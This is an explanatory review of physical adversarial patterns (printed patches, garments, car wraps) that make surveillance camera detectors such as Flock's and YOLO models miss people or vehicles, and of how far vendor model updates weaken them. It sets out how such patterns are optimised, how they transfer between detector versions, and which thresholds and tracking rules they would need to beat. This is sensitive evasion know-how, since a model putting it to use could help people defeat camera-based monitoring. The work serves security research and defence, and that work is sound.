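# Whether vendor software updates neutralise physical adversarial attacks on deployed surveillance systems

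## How printed patterns fool camera detectors, and what an update changes

A physical adversarial pattern is a printed design, worn on clothing or fixed to a vehicle or placard, that makes a camera's software miss a person or object in plain view. Its designers compute it to cause errors in a detector, the model that finds objects in an image and gives each a box, a class (such as "person" or "car") and a confidence score. Unlike ordinary camouflage, many of these patterns make the wearer more conspicuous to people. A design that covers only a small area is called a patch.

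A adversarial pattern stays the same once it is printed on cloth or vinyl, while vendors can still change the detector it is meant to fool. They retrain their models, replace them with newer ones and alter the surrounding software, and any of these changes counts as a model update. An update may stop an old pattern from working or may have no effect on it, which matters to camera operators who rely on updates for defence.

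In August 2026, the security specialist Bill Swearingen brought a Toyota Yaris covered in a computed pattern to the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* describes his project, noRecognition, which targets the roadside cameras of Flock Safety, a US company that reads licence plates for police. The public evidence is limited to one physical test on one Flock camera, with no independent audit, according to Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech news article. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns unpublished because camera operators could retrain their models on them. The Czech article also mentions a 2025 Czech public tender for vehicle recognition that provides for regular updates of the algorithms.

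### One image through a surveillance system

A camera's own processor sets the exposure, reduces noise in the sensor's image, and resizes and compresses it. Unusually detailed information about these early steps became public in September 2026, after hackers took down a Flock camera and copied its storage. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported the findings of a joint analysis by 404 Media and WIRED. According to a passage reprinted in Townhall's *Hackers Reveal the Terrifying Truth About the Flock Surveillance State* (2026), movement triggers a rapid series of photographs, about 28 for a typical vehicle and more than 100 for some. The camera varies the exposure to capture both the plate and the wider scene. It then scans the images, crops the useful frames and sends them to Flock over the mobile network.

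The image then goes to the detector. YOLOv2, a widely used detector that appears in the experiments below, processes the whole image in a single pass and outputs a grid 32 times coarser than the input. Each grid cell holds five candidate boxes, and each candidate has a position, a size, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for every class. An image 416 pixels square therefore yields 845 candidates, nearly all of them useless. The software discards every candidate whose score falls below the confidence threshold. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap on the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the rest.

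Most systems then link detections across frames into a track, the record of one object as it moves through the video, so an object can still count even if the detector misses it in some frames. Frigate, an open-source video recorder with built-in object detection, applies two cut-offs, according to Frigate's *Object filters*. A single detection must reach a minimum score (0.5 in the sample settings) to start a track, and the track's median score must reach a higher threshold (0.7) before the object counts as real. In the worked example in Frigate's *Reducing false positives*, a frame that scores below the minimum enters the history as zero, and the object still qualifies two frames later. Because the rule uses the median, a pattern has to hold the score down in about half the frames or more to keep the object from counting.

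The central point of Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro's (2026) survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, is that suppressing a detector in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers the object's identity over time. They add that many night-time installations combine visible-light and thermal cameras, so an operator may learn little about these installations from a result for colour images alone.

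In the last stages, software compares a plate or a face with a list, raises an alert if it finds a match, and files the record for later searches. The Flock camera itself detects people, vehicles, plates and bicycles, while the company's servers appear to read the plate and identify the vehicle's make, model and colour. According to the blog beSpacific, police can receive an alert when a plate belongs, for instance, to a stolen vehicle or a missing person.

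The printed patterns discussed here act on the detector, the software that finds people and cars in the image. They don't affect the camera's sensor, so a human watching the footage will still see the person or car, along with the pattern. But the detector doesn't draw a box around the person or car, and without that box the system produces no track, database entry or alert. Other attacks target later stages of the system. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) sorts the literature into attacks on detection, identification, tracking and action recognition.

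Because the recording is intact, an operator who keeps it can run a newer detector over it next year, so a pattern that defeats the present model may still fail to protect its wearer later. This is possible only if the footage was kept, and storage rules often depend on the detector. In one sample configuration from Frigate, the recorder keeps all video for three days, video with motion for seven, and after that, up to day 30, only video that overlaps with an alert or a detection. Footage of a person whom the detector misses is therefore deleted after a week. A stricter setting in Frigate's documentation keeps video only during an alert, so a successful pattern leaves no recording. Something similar could happen on a camera that uploads only selected crops, if it relies on its on-board detector to choose them.

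The Flock software can still detect a plate when it misses the vehicle, because it treats plates as separate objects. A wrap that suppresses the "vehicle" box leaves the plate as legible as it was. The plate detector also produces false positives even without an adversarial pattern. In one recovered video, it cropped an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag as a plate, according to Blaze Media's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026).

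### How a pattern is computed

The computation is an optimisation. It starts from random colours, measures how confidently the detector still finds the object, and adjusts the colours a little in whichever direction lowers that confidence, many times over. In general form:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ t\sim T}\Big[\,s_{\theta}\big(x\oplus t(P)\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the pattern and $P^{*}$ is the best one found. The image $x$ contains the object to be hidden and comes from a collection $X$. The random change $t$, in size, angle, light or noise, comes from a range $T$, and $x\oplus t(P)$ is the image with the changed pattern placed on the object. The function $s_{\theta}$ gives the detector's score for that object, where $\theta$ is the detector's weights, the millions of numbers set in training. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all those images and changes.

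Averaging over many viewing conditions lets a pattern work outside the computer. Earlier adversarial images, computed for one exact picture, tended to lose their effect when the viewpoint or the light changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) solved this by optimising over a distribution of such changes, a method they called expectation over transformation. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, an image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 and a turtle in only 2. A printed baseball designed to pass for an espresso was less effective, with 59 photographs labelled espresso and 10 labelled baseball. They also found that the wider the range of changes a design has to withstand, the more it generally has to alter the object's appearance.

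The first well-known printable patch, a 2017 sticker by Brown and colleagues, made a classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image, label a banana as a toaster (described in eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Adversarial Example in Physical World*). Early physical attacks on detectors concentrated on stop signs, which all look alike. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) say they were the first to attempt such an attack on a class as varied as people. They computed a patch about 40 centimetres square, to be held in front of the body, against the YOLOv2 detector, keeping the detector's weights fixed and changing only the patch.

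Thys and colleagues measured the effect by pasting patches into a standard set of pedestrian photographs and counting how many people the detector still found at a confidence threshold of 0.4. It found 100 percent without a patch, 87.14 percent with a patch of random noise, and 26.46 percent with their best patch. The 100 percent is true by construction, because the detector's own output on the clean images served as the correct answer. The noise patch shows that simply covering part of a person reduces detections, so only about 61 of the 74 percentage points lost with the best patch are due to its computed pattern. For the printed version, they provide video footage and their judgement that it works quite well if the holder keeps it in the right position, but no count.

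In a later experiment, reported in *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed patches for T-shirts, including simulated creases among the random changes used in the design. Against YOLOv3-tiny, a small detector suited to processors inside cameras, the patches succeeded in 84.56 percent of cases when pasted into images and 65 percent in the physical world. Digital results seem to overstate how well a printed garment works, even before any software update.

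The attacker computes the pattern $P$ for a fixed $\theta$. Once printed, $P$ can't change, but a vendor update may change $\theta$. The pattern may then work less well, because it was optimised for the old $\theta$. It may also remain effective, because two detectors trained on similar pictures may share the weakness it exploits.

### Access, transfer and survival

How an attacker can compute the pattern depends on how much they know about $\theta$. Athalye and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has access to the model and its gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each colour. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access. They may estimate the gradient from the model's outputs for a large number of queries, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library for such tests, explains. Or they may compute the pattern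 on a surrogate model, which they can inspect and which stands in for the vendor's hidden one, and hope for transfer, meaning that the pattern also works on a model it was not computed on.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the models in commercial detectors, but they can sometimes recover them. WIRED ran detection models recovered from a Flock camera on its own test footage, and they detected a person in an ordinary selfie, according to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*. A copied model matches the deployed cameras only until the vendor ships new weights.

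An update turns every old pattern into a transfer attack, with the previous version of the detector acting as a surrogate for the current one. Whether the pattern still works depends on how much the two versions have in common. Early results suggest that the outcome varies. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a quite different design. They also found that patches computed to lower the "person" class score sometimes drifted towards another class, in one case a teddy bear, and they expected such patches to transfer less well to models whose training data contained no teddy bears.

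Two measures make the comparison exact. The attack success rate is the share of objects, among those the detector finds without the pattern, that it misses when the pattern is present. For the best patch of Thys and colleagues it is 73.54 percent. The survival ratio is the attack success rate after an update divided by the rate before it. With invented numbers:

Before the update, the detector misses 80 of 100 people who wear the pattern, so the attack success rate is 0.80. After the update, it misses 20 of 100, so the rate falls to 0.20. The survival ratio is the rate after the update divided by the rate before it, or 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

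A ratio of 1 means that the update made no difference, and a ratio near 0 means that the pattern has lost nearly all its effect. The ratio is hard to interpret without the two rates used to calculate it. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 both give 0.5, but the updated detector still misses nearly half the wearers in the first case and only one in twenty in the second.

### Five kinds of update

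Vendors call very different changes "updates", and an update's effect on a printed pattern depends on which part of the system it changes.

A security fix repairs the software around the detection model without changing the model itself. In the Flock camera, for example, the hackers found an encryption key in an unencrypted part of the storage. Fixing that flaw would protect the recordings but leave the detection scores unchanged, so the survival ratio would stay at 1. Such a release could disturb a pattern only if it also changed exposure, resizing or compression, which would give the detector slightly different pixels. Patterns computed over random changes of light and noise should tolerate modest shifts like these, although Dela Cruz and colleagues list variation in the camera's image processing among the conditions that researchers have tested too little.

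A new threshold changes which detections the software keeps, but not their scores. Suppose a pattern lowers a person's score from 0.90 to 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 would discard the detection, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 would restore it. If the pattern lowers the score to 0.05, no usable threshold helps. A lower threshold also causes more shadows, signs and dogs to be detected as people. On systems like Frigate, the operator can change the threshold without the vendor, for all cameras or for one.

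Retraining changes the model's weights, $\theta$, but not its design. The vendor may have added new footage for ordinary reasons, in which case any loss of the pattern's effectiveness is a side effect. Or the vendor may have deliberately trained the model on patterned images so that it learns to resist them, which is known as adversarial training. Training a commercial detector takes continuous human work. Flock, for example, has employed overseas gig workers to build its AI, according to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build Its Surveillance AI*, but this is little evidence of how often new weights reach the cameras or whether any of the training images show adversarial patterns.

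A new architecture changes the model's structure as well as its weights, so it should weaken a pattern's effect more than retraining does. The poor transfer of patterns from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN suggests the same, but how far this holds between successive versions of the same product line would have to be measured.

An added check runs alongside the detector, which stays as weak as it was. Dela Cruz and colleagues mention software that flags suspicious breaks in a track, and systems that raise a warning when the visible and thermal images disagree. The system may then raise an alarm even if the detector misses the wearer as often as before, so testing the detector alone would give a survival ratio of 1 and miss the improvement. Dela Cruz and colleagues also caution that many apparent gains in robustness disappear when the camera, the distance or the kind of garment changes.

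Of the five kinds of update, only the pure security fix has no effect on whether a pattern works. An operator who knows only that the cameras are "up to date" cannot tell whether anything relevant has changed or, on a system such as Flock's that splits the work between cameras and servers, where it changed. The camera runs around 20 built-in apps, one of which receives updates, but the models that appear to read plates and recognise makes are on the servers. New weights on the servers cannot help identify a vehicle that the camera's detector has missed.

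An update can also help the attacker. An input that the old model handled correctly but the updated model gets wrong is called a negative flip, and a pattern that failed last year may start working this way. A survival ratio can therefore exceed 1. After any of these updates, the attacker can also compute a new pattern using knowledge of the new defence, which researchers call an adaptive attack. The old shirt may no longer work, but a new print costs the attacker far less than a new detector costs the vendor, provided the attacker has access to the new model or a close enough substitute.

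## What happens to an old pattern when a newer detector replaces the old one

An old pattern usually loses part of its effect when a newer detector replaces the old one, but seldom all of it. The table below lists twenty published comparisons between an older and a newer detector of the same family. The pattern kept about a third of its effect or less in ten of them, and about half or more in the other ten.

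None of the twenty cases involves a vendor's update. Vendors don't publish their old and new models, so researchers work with public detectors, most often versions of YOLO. Several teams have released numbered versions of YOLO, and a new number generally means a new architecture as well as new weights. The developers aimed for accuracy and speed, so any resistance a newer version has to an old patch is a side effect.

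### The first tests, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv3

Early results suggested that newer detectors helped the operator. Reviewing that work in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) report that the patches Thys and colleagues computed for YOLOv2 transfer poorly to YOLOv3. They attribute this to YOLOv3's better detection of small objects and its ability to give one object several labels.

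Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, measured the same step with a car. They mounted flat screens on a car parked in an underground car park, displayed adversarial patches on them, and switched the patches by hand as a camera moved in a quarter circle around the car, four metres away. They counted the attack as successful in each video frame where the detector did not report a car, even if it reported a bus or a truck instead.

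The patches came in three versions, which lowered the objectness score, the class score or the product of the two. They succeeded in 40, 41.3 and 80 percent of frames respectively against YOLOv2, but in only 10.5, 13.8 and 11.7 percent against YOLOv3, where the third version lost its advantage. None of them transferred to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN, which have quite different designs.

The results behind the averages differed by viewing angle. Hoory and colleagues report that on YOLOv3 the patches still worked very well from behind the car but failed from the side, though they give no separate figures. An operator whose cameras film the backs of cars would have gained much less from this upgrade than the average suggests.

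In the same study, the attack still reached 71 percent on a Fiat and 51 percent on a Toyota, although the patches had been computed for a Hyundai. Against the original YOLOv2, the best version fell from 80 to 23.2 percent outdoors at noon on a sunny day, so sunlight on the screens weakened the attack nearly as much as the new detector did.

### Twenty comparisons

The attack success rate is the share of frames in which the detector misses its target. Many later papers instead report average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it adds false boxes or misplaces boxes. A pattern's effect is then the drop in AP it causes. If a detector scores 100 on plain photographs and 20 on the same photographs with the pattern pasted in, the effect is 80 points. Each survival ratio below is the pattern's effect on the newer detector divided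 by its effect on the older one.

Most of the later entries concern patterns worn by people. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) searched for natural-looking patches using only the detectors' outputs, and tested them mainly on the kind of small models that run on edge devices such as cameras. In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) blanked out random blocks of the patch while computing it, so that the remaining parts had to work without them. They compared the result with AdvTexture, a repeating clothing pattern from 2022.

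Li, Liang and Xiao (2025), in *UV-Attack*, designed textures for whole outfits on a computer model of a moving body and ran five earlier designs through the same test. The most recent method, TriPatch, comes from Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. It lowers the detector's confidence score, shifts its bounding boxes off the person and disrupts the step that removes overlapping boxes.

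| Pattern | Tested by | Made on | Newer detector | Effect before | Effect after | Survival ratio | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens on a car, objectness | Hoory and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | 40.0% | 10.5% | 0.26 | Physical |
| Screens on a car, class | Hoory and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | 41.3% | 13.8% | 0.33 | Physical |
| Screens on a car, both scores | Hoory and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | 80.0% | 11.7% | 0.15 | Physical |
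| AdvTexture | Cheng and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | 63.5 points | 12.0 points | 0.19 | Digital |
| AdvTexture | Cheng and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | 63.5 points | 9.3 points | 0.15 | Digital |
| DePatch | Cheng and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | 79.9 points | 67.9 points | 0.85 | Digital |
| DePatch | Cheng and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | 79.9 points | 39.6 points | 0.50 | Digital |
| DePatch, clothing version | Cheng and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | 75.4 points | 72.1 points | 0.96 | Digital |
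| DePatch, clothing version | Cheng and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | 75.4 points | 47.4 points | 0.63 | Digital |
| Natural-looking patch | Lapid and colleagues | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | 76.8 points | 42.1 points | 0.55 | Digital |
| Natural-looking patch | Lapid and colleagues | Tiny-YOLOv3 | YOLOv5s | 76.8 points | 58.0 points | 0.76 | Digital |
| Natural-looking patch | Lapid and colleagues | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | 76.7 points | 57.6 points | 0.75 | Digital |
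| Five earlier designs | Li and colleagues | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 | 42.1–93.2% | 6.4–18.3% | 0.14–0.24 | Digital |
| UV-Attack | Li and colleagues | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 | 97.2% | 58.6% | 0.60 | Digital |
| TriPatch | Yan and colleagues | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | 93.8 points | 80.2 or 91.1 points | 0.85 or 0.97 | Digital |
| TriPatch | Yan and colleagues | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | 92.6 points | 74.3 or 87.6 points | 0.80 or 0.95 | Digital |

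Percentages are success rates and points are lost AP. The five earlier designs count as five comparisons.

The even split can't be used to estimate how often updates work, because the results may depend on who tested the patterns. Every ratio of about one half or more comes from the paper that introduced the pattern, while seven of the ten low ratios are for rival designs that those papers included for comparison. Inventors have reasons to choose conditions that suit their own design, and a rival design may do badly in conditions it wasn't designed for. For instance, Li and colleagues took single patches meant for the front of a T-shirt and repeated them across a whole outfit.

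For AdvTexture, at least, two separate groups found similar losses. The pattern kept 15 percent of its effect when YOLOv5 replaced YOLOv2 in one group's tests, and 14 percent when YOLOv8 replaced YOLOv3 in the other's. A shirt with this pattern would probably do little against a detector a few versions newer than the one its designers attacked.

The newer designs last longer, even allowing for some optimism in their inventors' results. Between YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, AdvTexture's success rate fell from 45.9 to 6.4 percent, while UV-Attack's fell from 97.2 to 58.6 percent. The value of an upgrade therefore depends as much on which patterns people are wearing as on the detector.

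Successive upgrades don't always add protection. In the results of Lapid and colleagues, a patch made on Tiny-YOLOv3 lost nearly half its effect on Tiny-YOLOv4, then recovered much of it on YOLOv5s. An operator who installed those models in turn would have lost much of the first upgrade's protection against that patch with the second. One of the weaker search methods in the same paper produced a patch that was more effective on a newer model. It lowered AP by 31.8 points on Tiny-YOLOv3 and 45.9 on YOLOv5s, a survival ratio of 1.44.

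Part of an old pattern's remaining effect probably comes just from covering the person, an effect Thys and colleagues had already seen with random noise. Even the least effective patches tested by Lapid and colleagues lowered the scores of the three small YOLO models by about 15 to 22 points. A new detector removes this part of the effect only if it is better at recognising partly hidden people.

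### TriPatch's claim of persistence

Yan and colleagues make the strongest claim that old patterns keep working. They conclude that basic weaknesses persist from one version of YOLO to the next despite improvements to the architecture. They tested eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 plus Faster R-CNN, on two sets of photographs. With the patch in place, AP was 45 or lower for every detector on both sets.

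In the TriPatch paper, the grid's heading and the prose conflict on whether the rows or the columns list the attacked detectors, so the table here gives two values for each TriPatch entry. The prose version is more plausible, because under the other a patch made on YOLOv2 would reduce YOLOv9's AP to 0.31, while a patch made on YOLOv9 itself reduces it only to 6.95. Under either version, the old patch keeps at least 80 percent of its effect in both steps shown.

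The comparison includes no random patch of the same size, so it is unclear how many of the lost points come from covering the person. The paper also reports a physical test with a printed patch 24 centimetres square, but only at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, much closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film. That test varies distance and angle but doesn't compare an older detector with a newer one, so the claim that the patch keeps working across versions is based only on images with the patch pasted in.

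### When a lower AP is not a missed person

A more serious defect of AP for a surveillance operator is that it penalises a detector for misplacing a box, even though a misplaced "person" box can still start a track and raise an alert. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their patches sometimes only displace the box, which is of limited use for avoiding detection. TriPatch is designed to push boxes off the person. Survival ratios based on AP may therefore overstate the threat to the operator.

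In Li and colleagues' test with unfamiliar poses, AdvTexture appeared to hide 17.9 percent of people from Fast R-CNN when a detection had to overlap the person by at least half, but only 1.5 percent when an overlap of one percent was enough. In nearly all of the apparent successes, the detector had drawn a box but misplaced it.

UV-Attack sets the required overlap at ten percent in its comparison between detectors, which makes its entries in the table the best guide among the digital results to whether an upgraded camera would still miss someone. If misses occurred throughout a video at the 58.6 percent rate UV-Attack achieves on YOLOv8, they would be just about enough to defeat a recorder such as Frigate, which judges an object by its median score. The five earlier designs, at 18.3 percent or less, would fail against the same rule.

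### Twenty-eight detectors against 280 patches

The table has only a few entries for each detector, and most of its older models are well out of date. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), at the Fraunhofer institute IOSB in Germany, made a wider comparison in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, attacking 28 detectors. These included several sizes of YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, the related YOLO-NAS, and RT-DETR, the only one from outside the YOLO family.

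The researchers used the method of Thys and colleagues to compute ten patches on each of 28 detectors, then tested all 280 patches on every detector. They made the patches using one set of pedestrian photographs, INRIA Person. To test each patch, they pasted it onto the middle of every person, first in other INRIA Person photographs and then in COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and measured how far the mean average precision (AP) fell.

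The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models lost the least to patches made on the other families, so a vendor moving to one of them from YOLOv7 or YOLOv8 could expect old patterns to work less well. Yan and colleagues found something similar, if the prose reading of their grid is right. Patches made on other detectors left YOLOv5 with an AP of about 5 to 11, YOLOv8 with 12 to 21 and YOLOv9 with 15 to 26, and even at 26 the detector has mostly failed. The older YOLOv4 did better than all three, at 22 to 37, so a higher version number does not guarantee more resistance.

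The gain in resistance held only for networks that were large enough, and the detector inside a camera has to be small to run on the camera's own processor. A vendor that adopts the smallest version of a new generation may therefore get little of this gain.

The larger models in these two families, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, also produced the patches that transferred best, and within a family larger networks generally produced better patches than smaller ones. A vendor that moves to YOLOv10 gains some protection from old patterns, but an attacker can then use a large YOLOv10 model to make new patterns that are more likely to survive the next upgrade. The attacker can do this even though the large model doesn't fit on the camera, because it runs on the attacker's own computer.

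Patches made on YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred poorly. Oddly, patches from almost every other family did more damage to YOLO-NAS than patches computed on YOLO-NAS itself. If YOLO-NAS were the new detector, testing it only with its own patches would make it look safer than it is. A collection of old patches from other models would be a harder test.

RT-DETR followed the same trend, although it resisted patches from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 better. Replacing either of those detectors with RT-DETR therefore looks like one of the more useful changes in the study.

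The results also depended on the test photographs. The patches generally did more damage on COCO than on INRIA Person, and YOLOv7 in particular was much more vulnerable on COCO. Patches of random noise had almost no effect on INRIA Person but a much larger effect on COCO, whose scenes are more complex. A vendor could report a good or a poor result for the same update by choosing which photographs to test on.

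Bayer and colleagues also tried plain grey patches, and found that all the networks seemed sensitive to one particular mid-grey. Their hypothesis, which they leave for others to test, is that this sensitivity comes from training, where developers commonly use the same grey to fill the empty space around and between images. If so, the weakness persisted through several generations of architecture because the training routine stayed the same.

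The study is the broadest of those here, and all of it is digital. It shows its results as colours in a grid, and the text describes which patches and detectors did better without giving the size of each drop. The results therefore support a ranking but don't provide the survival ratios needed for the table.

### Moving to a different family of detector

A vendor may also switch to a different family of detectors. The screen patches failed on Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which suggests that switching families is a better defence than upgrading to a newer version, and one result from Lapid and colleagues supports this. Their patch for Tiny-YOLOv3 lowered that model's AP by 76.8 points but lowered the AP of DETR, a transformer-based detector, by only 17.7. That is a survival ratio of 0.23, compared with 0.76 for the move to YOLOv5s.

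Other results suggest the opposite. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, AdvTexture kept 24.5 points of its effect on Faster R-CNN and 29.2 on Mask R-CNN, but 12.0 on the newer YOLOv3 and 9.3 on the newer YOLOv5. A DePatch pattern made on Faster R-CNN lowered AP to 25.7 on YOLOv3, close to the 22.9 on Faster R-CNN itself.

How much a replacement helps also depends on which detector replaces which. UV-Attack textures made on Fast R-CNN hid 98.4 percent of people from that detector and 50.5 percent from YOLOv3. Textures made on YOLOv3 hid 97.2 percent from YOLOv3 but only 23.3 percent from Fast R-CNN. Switching from YOLOv3 to Fast R-CNN would therefore have cut the success rate of old patterns by about 74 percentage points, compared with 48 for the opposite switch.

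Li and colleagues also had clothes made, and theirs are the only figures in this section for printed fabric tested against more than one detector. Long-sleeved tops and trousers with a texture computed on Fast R-CNN succeeded against that detector in 82 percent of video frames, and against Mask R-CNN in 78 percent. Against Deformable DETR, a transformer-based model from a different family and five years newer than Fast R-CNN, they succeeded in 65 percent. That is a survival ratio of 0.79, so the newer detector removed about a fifth of the clothes' effect.

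That is far from the near-complete failure of the screen patches in 2020, and it shows that printed patterns don't always stop working when the architecture changes. It doesn't prove that patterns in general have become more durable, because the two tests differ in almost every respect, including the object, the material and the amount of surface covered.

The garments' effect depended more on the confidence threshold with YOLOv8, RetinaNet and FCOS than with the R-CNN models. An operator who installs one of the first three may therefore gain or lose protection because of the threshold that comes with it, apart from any effect of the new weights.

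### From public versions to a vendor's update

In every comparison in the table, the newer detector has a different architecture from the older one. Retraining an existing architecture should weaken an old pattern less, and experiments with drone footage support this. In the best cases, patches worked almost as well on copies of the same detector trained from a different random start as they did on the original. But a vendor's retraining usually adds new images, and the comparisons in the table don't separate the effect of new images from the effect of a new architecture.

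The public detectors also share much of their training data, since the Hoory, Lapid and Bayer studies all used models trained on COCO. In a 2021 experiment summarised by Bayer and colleagues, Staff and colleagues attacked detectors trained on different sets of images and found that attacks transferred better when the training data overlapped more. Some of the patterns' survival in the table may therefore come from shared training images, and patterns would probably survive less well between detectors with no training images in common.

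How much this distorts the answer depends on which model the attacker used to compute the pattern. If it was the vendor's own earlier model, copied from a camera, the public results may be a fair guide, because the vendor probably trains its next version on much of the same footage, just as the public models share COCO. If it was a public model used as a surrogate, the vendor's detector may have been trained on quite different pictures. The pattern may then have been weak before any update, in which case the operator would be wrong to credit the update for its failure.

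These tests also include no YOLO version newer than YOLOv10, although YOLO11 and YOLO12 have since been released. The results so far give some reason to expect further gains in resistance, at least for large models, but none to expect complete protection.

All the patterns in the table came from an attack on a single detector, so they may be easier to defeat than a well-prepared attacker's. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, also computed patterns against several detectors at once. Such a pattern has to exploit something the detectors share, so replacing any one of them should do less to stop it.

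## What makes a pattern last across model versions

An old pattern keeps working on a new detector if the old and new detectors respond to the same pixels in much the same way. It also helps if the pattern pushed the old detector's score well below the confidence threshold, because the pattern can then lose some of its effect and still succeed.

### The basic relation

A detector computes an unbounded score for an object, called a logit, and then converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1. A logit of 3 gives a confidence of 95 percent, 0 gives 50 percent and −1 gives 27 percent. The gradient of the logit lists, for each pixel, how much the logit would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.

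Suppose an attacker may change the pixels by a total amount $\varepsilon$. The old model's logit falls furthest if every pixel moves against the old gradient $g_{old}$, in proportion to its entry. The fall is then $\Delta_{old}=\varepsilon\lVert g_{old}\rVert$, where the bars stand for the gradient's length. The new model has its own gradient on the same image, $g_{new}$. As long as neither gradient changes much while the pixels change, the same pattern lowers the new model's logit by

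$$\Delta_{new}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g_{new}\rVert\cos\theta=\Delta_{old}\times\frac{\lVert g_{new}\rVert}{\lVert g_{old}\rVert}\times\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if the models respond to the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 if their responses are unrelated. If it is negative, the pattern raises the new model's score.

This relation follows from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018). They showed that, under the same approximation, the cosine equals the effect of a transferred attack divided by the effect of an attack computed directly on the target. In their experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware, attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were better aligned. They tested only classifiers, so applying the result to detectors is an extrapolation.

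If both models detect a person with a logit of 3, a pattern that lowers the old model's logit by 4, to −1, cuts that model's confidence from 95 to 27 percent. At a threshold of 50 percent, the old model misses the person. If the two models' gradients have the same length and a cosine of 0.3, the pattern lowers the new model's logit by only 1.2, to 1.8. The new model's confidence is then 86 percent, so it detects the person. With a cosine of 0.8, the pattern lowers the new model's logit by 3.2, to −0.2, and its confidence of 45 percent is too low to detect the person.

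The length of the new gradient also matters. If it were half that of the old one, the pattern would lower the new logit by only 1.6 even at a cosine of 0.8, and the confidence would still be 80 percent. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which favours simpler functions during training, made gradients smaller and models harder to fool. They warn against comparing gradient sizes between different learning algorithms, so gradient size is more useful for assessing a retrained model than a new architecture.

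In the example, the new logit has to fall by at least 3 for the person to disappear, which requires a cosine of 0.75. A pattern that had pushed the old model's score lower could tolerate a larger change in the model:

| Old model's confidence with the pattern | Fall in the old logit | Lowest cosine at which the new model still misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 4 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 6 | 0.50 |
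| 0.1% | 10 | 0.30 |

An evaluator who records only that the old detector missed the person therefore can't tell how durable the pattern is; the detector's score is more informative. Lowering the detection threshold also reduces the margin. At a threshold of 0.3, the old model in the example would still miss the person, but the new model would miss them only if the cosine were at least 0.96.

The survival ratio differs from the cosine because a detection either passes the threshold or doesn't. At a cosine of 0.8, the example pattern keeps 80 percent of its effect on the score and still hides the person, but at 0.7 it keeps 70 percent, which is too little to hide them. The change is more gradual among many people with different starting scores, but a fairly small change in the model can still greatly reduce the number of misses. Gradients also differ from image to image, which may be why the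 screen patches of Hoory and colleagues worked on YOLOv3 from behind the car but failed from the side.

### Where the linear picture fails

A printed pattern can turn dark pixels nearly white, and the gradient usually doesn't stay the same over so large a change. Demontis and colleagues say the linear approximation can hold for large changes if the model's function is linear or only slightly curved, but deep detectors rarely are. The attacker also adjusts the pattern in many steps over many images, so the finished colours need not match the gradient on any one of them.

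Transferred patterns sometimes do more damage than patterns computed on the target itself, which the linear relation rules out when the total change is the same. In tests by Bayer and colleagues, for example, patches from other model families hurt YOLO-NAS more than its own patches did. This may be because the optimisation can get stuck in a poor solution on an irregular model, while a smoother surrogate leads it to a better one. Demontis and colleagues give this explanation for similar results of their own. The linear relation helps to explain why one update should weaken a pattern more than another, but it can't predict a survival ratio for a printed shirt.

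### Shared training data

Staff, Zhang and colleagues reported in *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors* (2021) that attacks transfer better between models whose training data overlap. Two models that learned from the same pictures are more likely to respond to the same pixels, which would explain this result.

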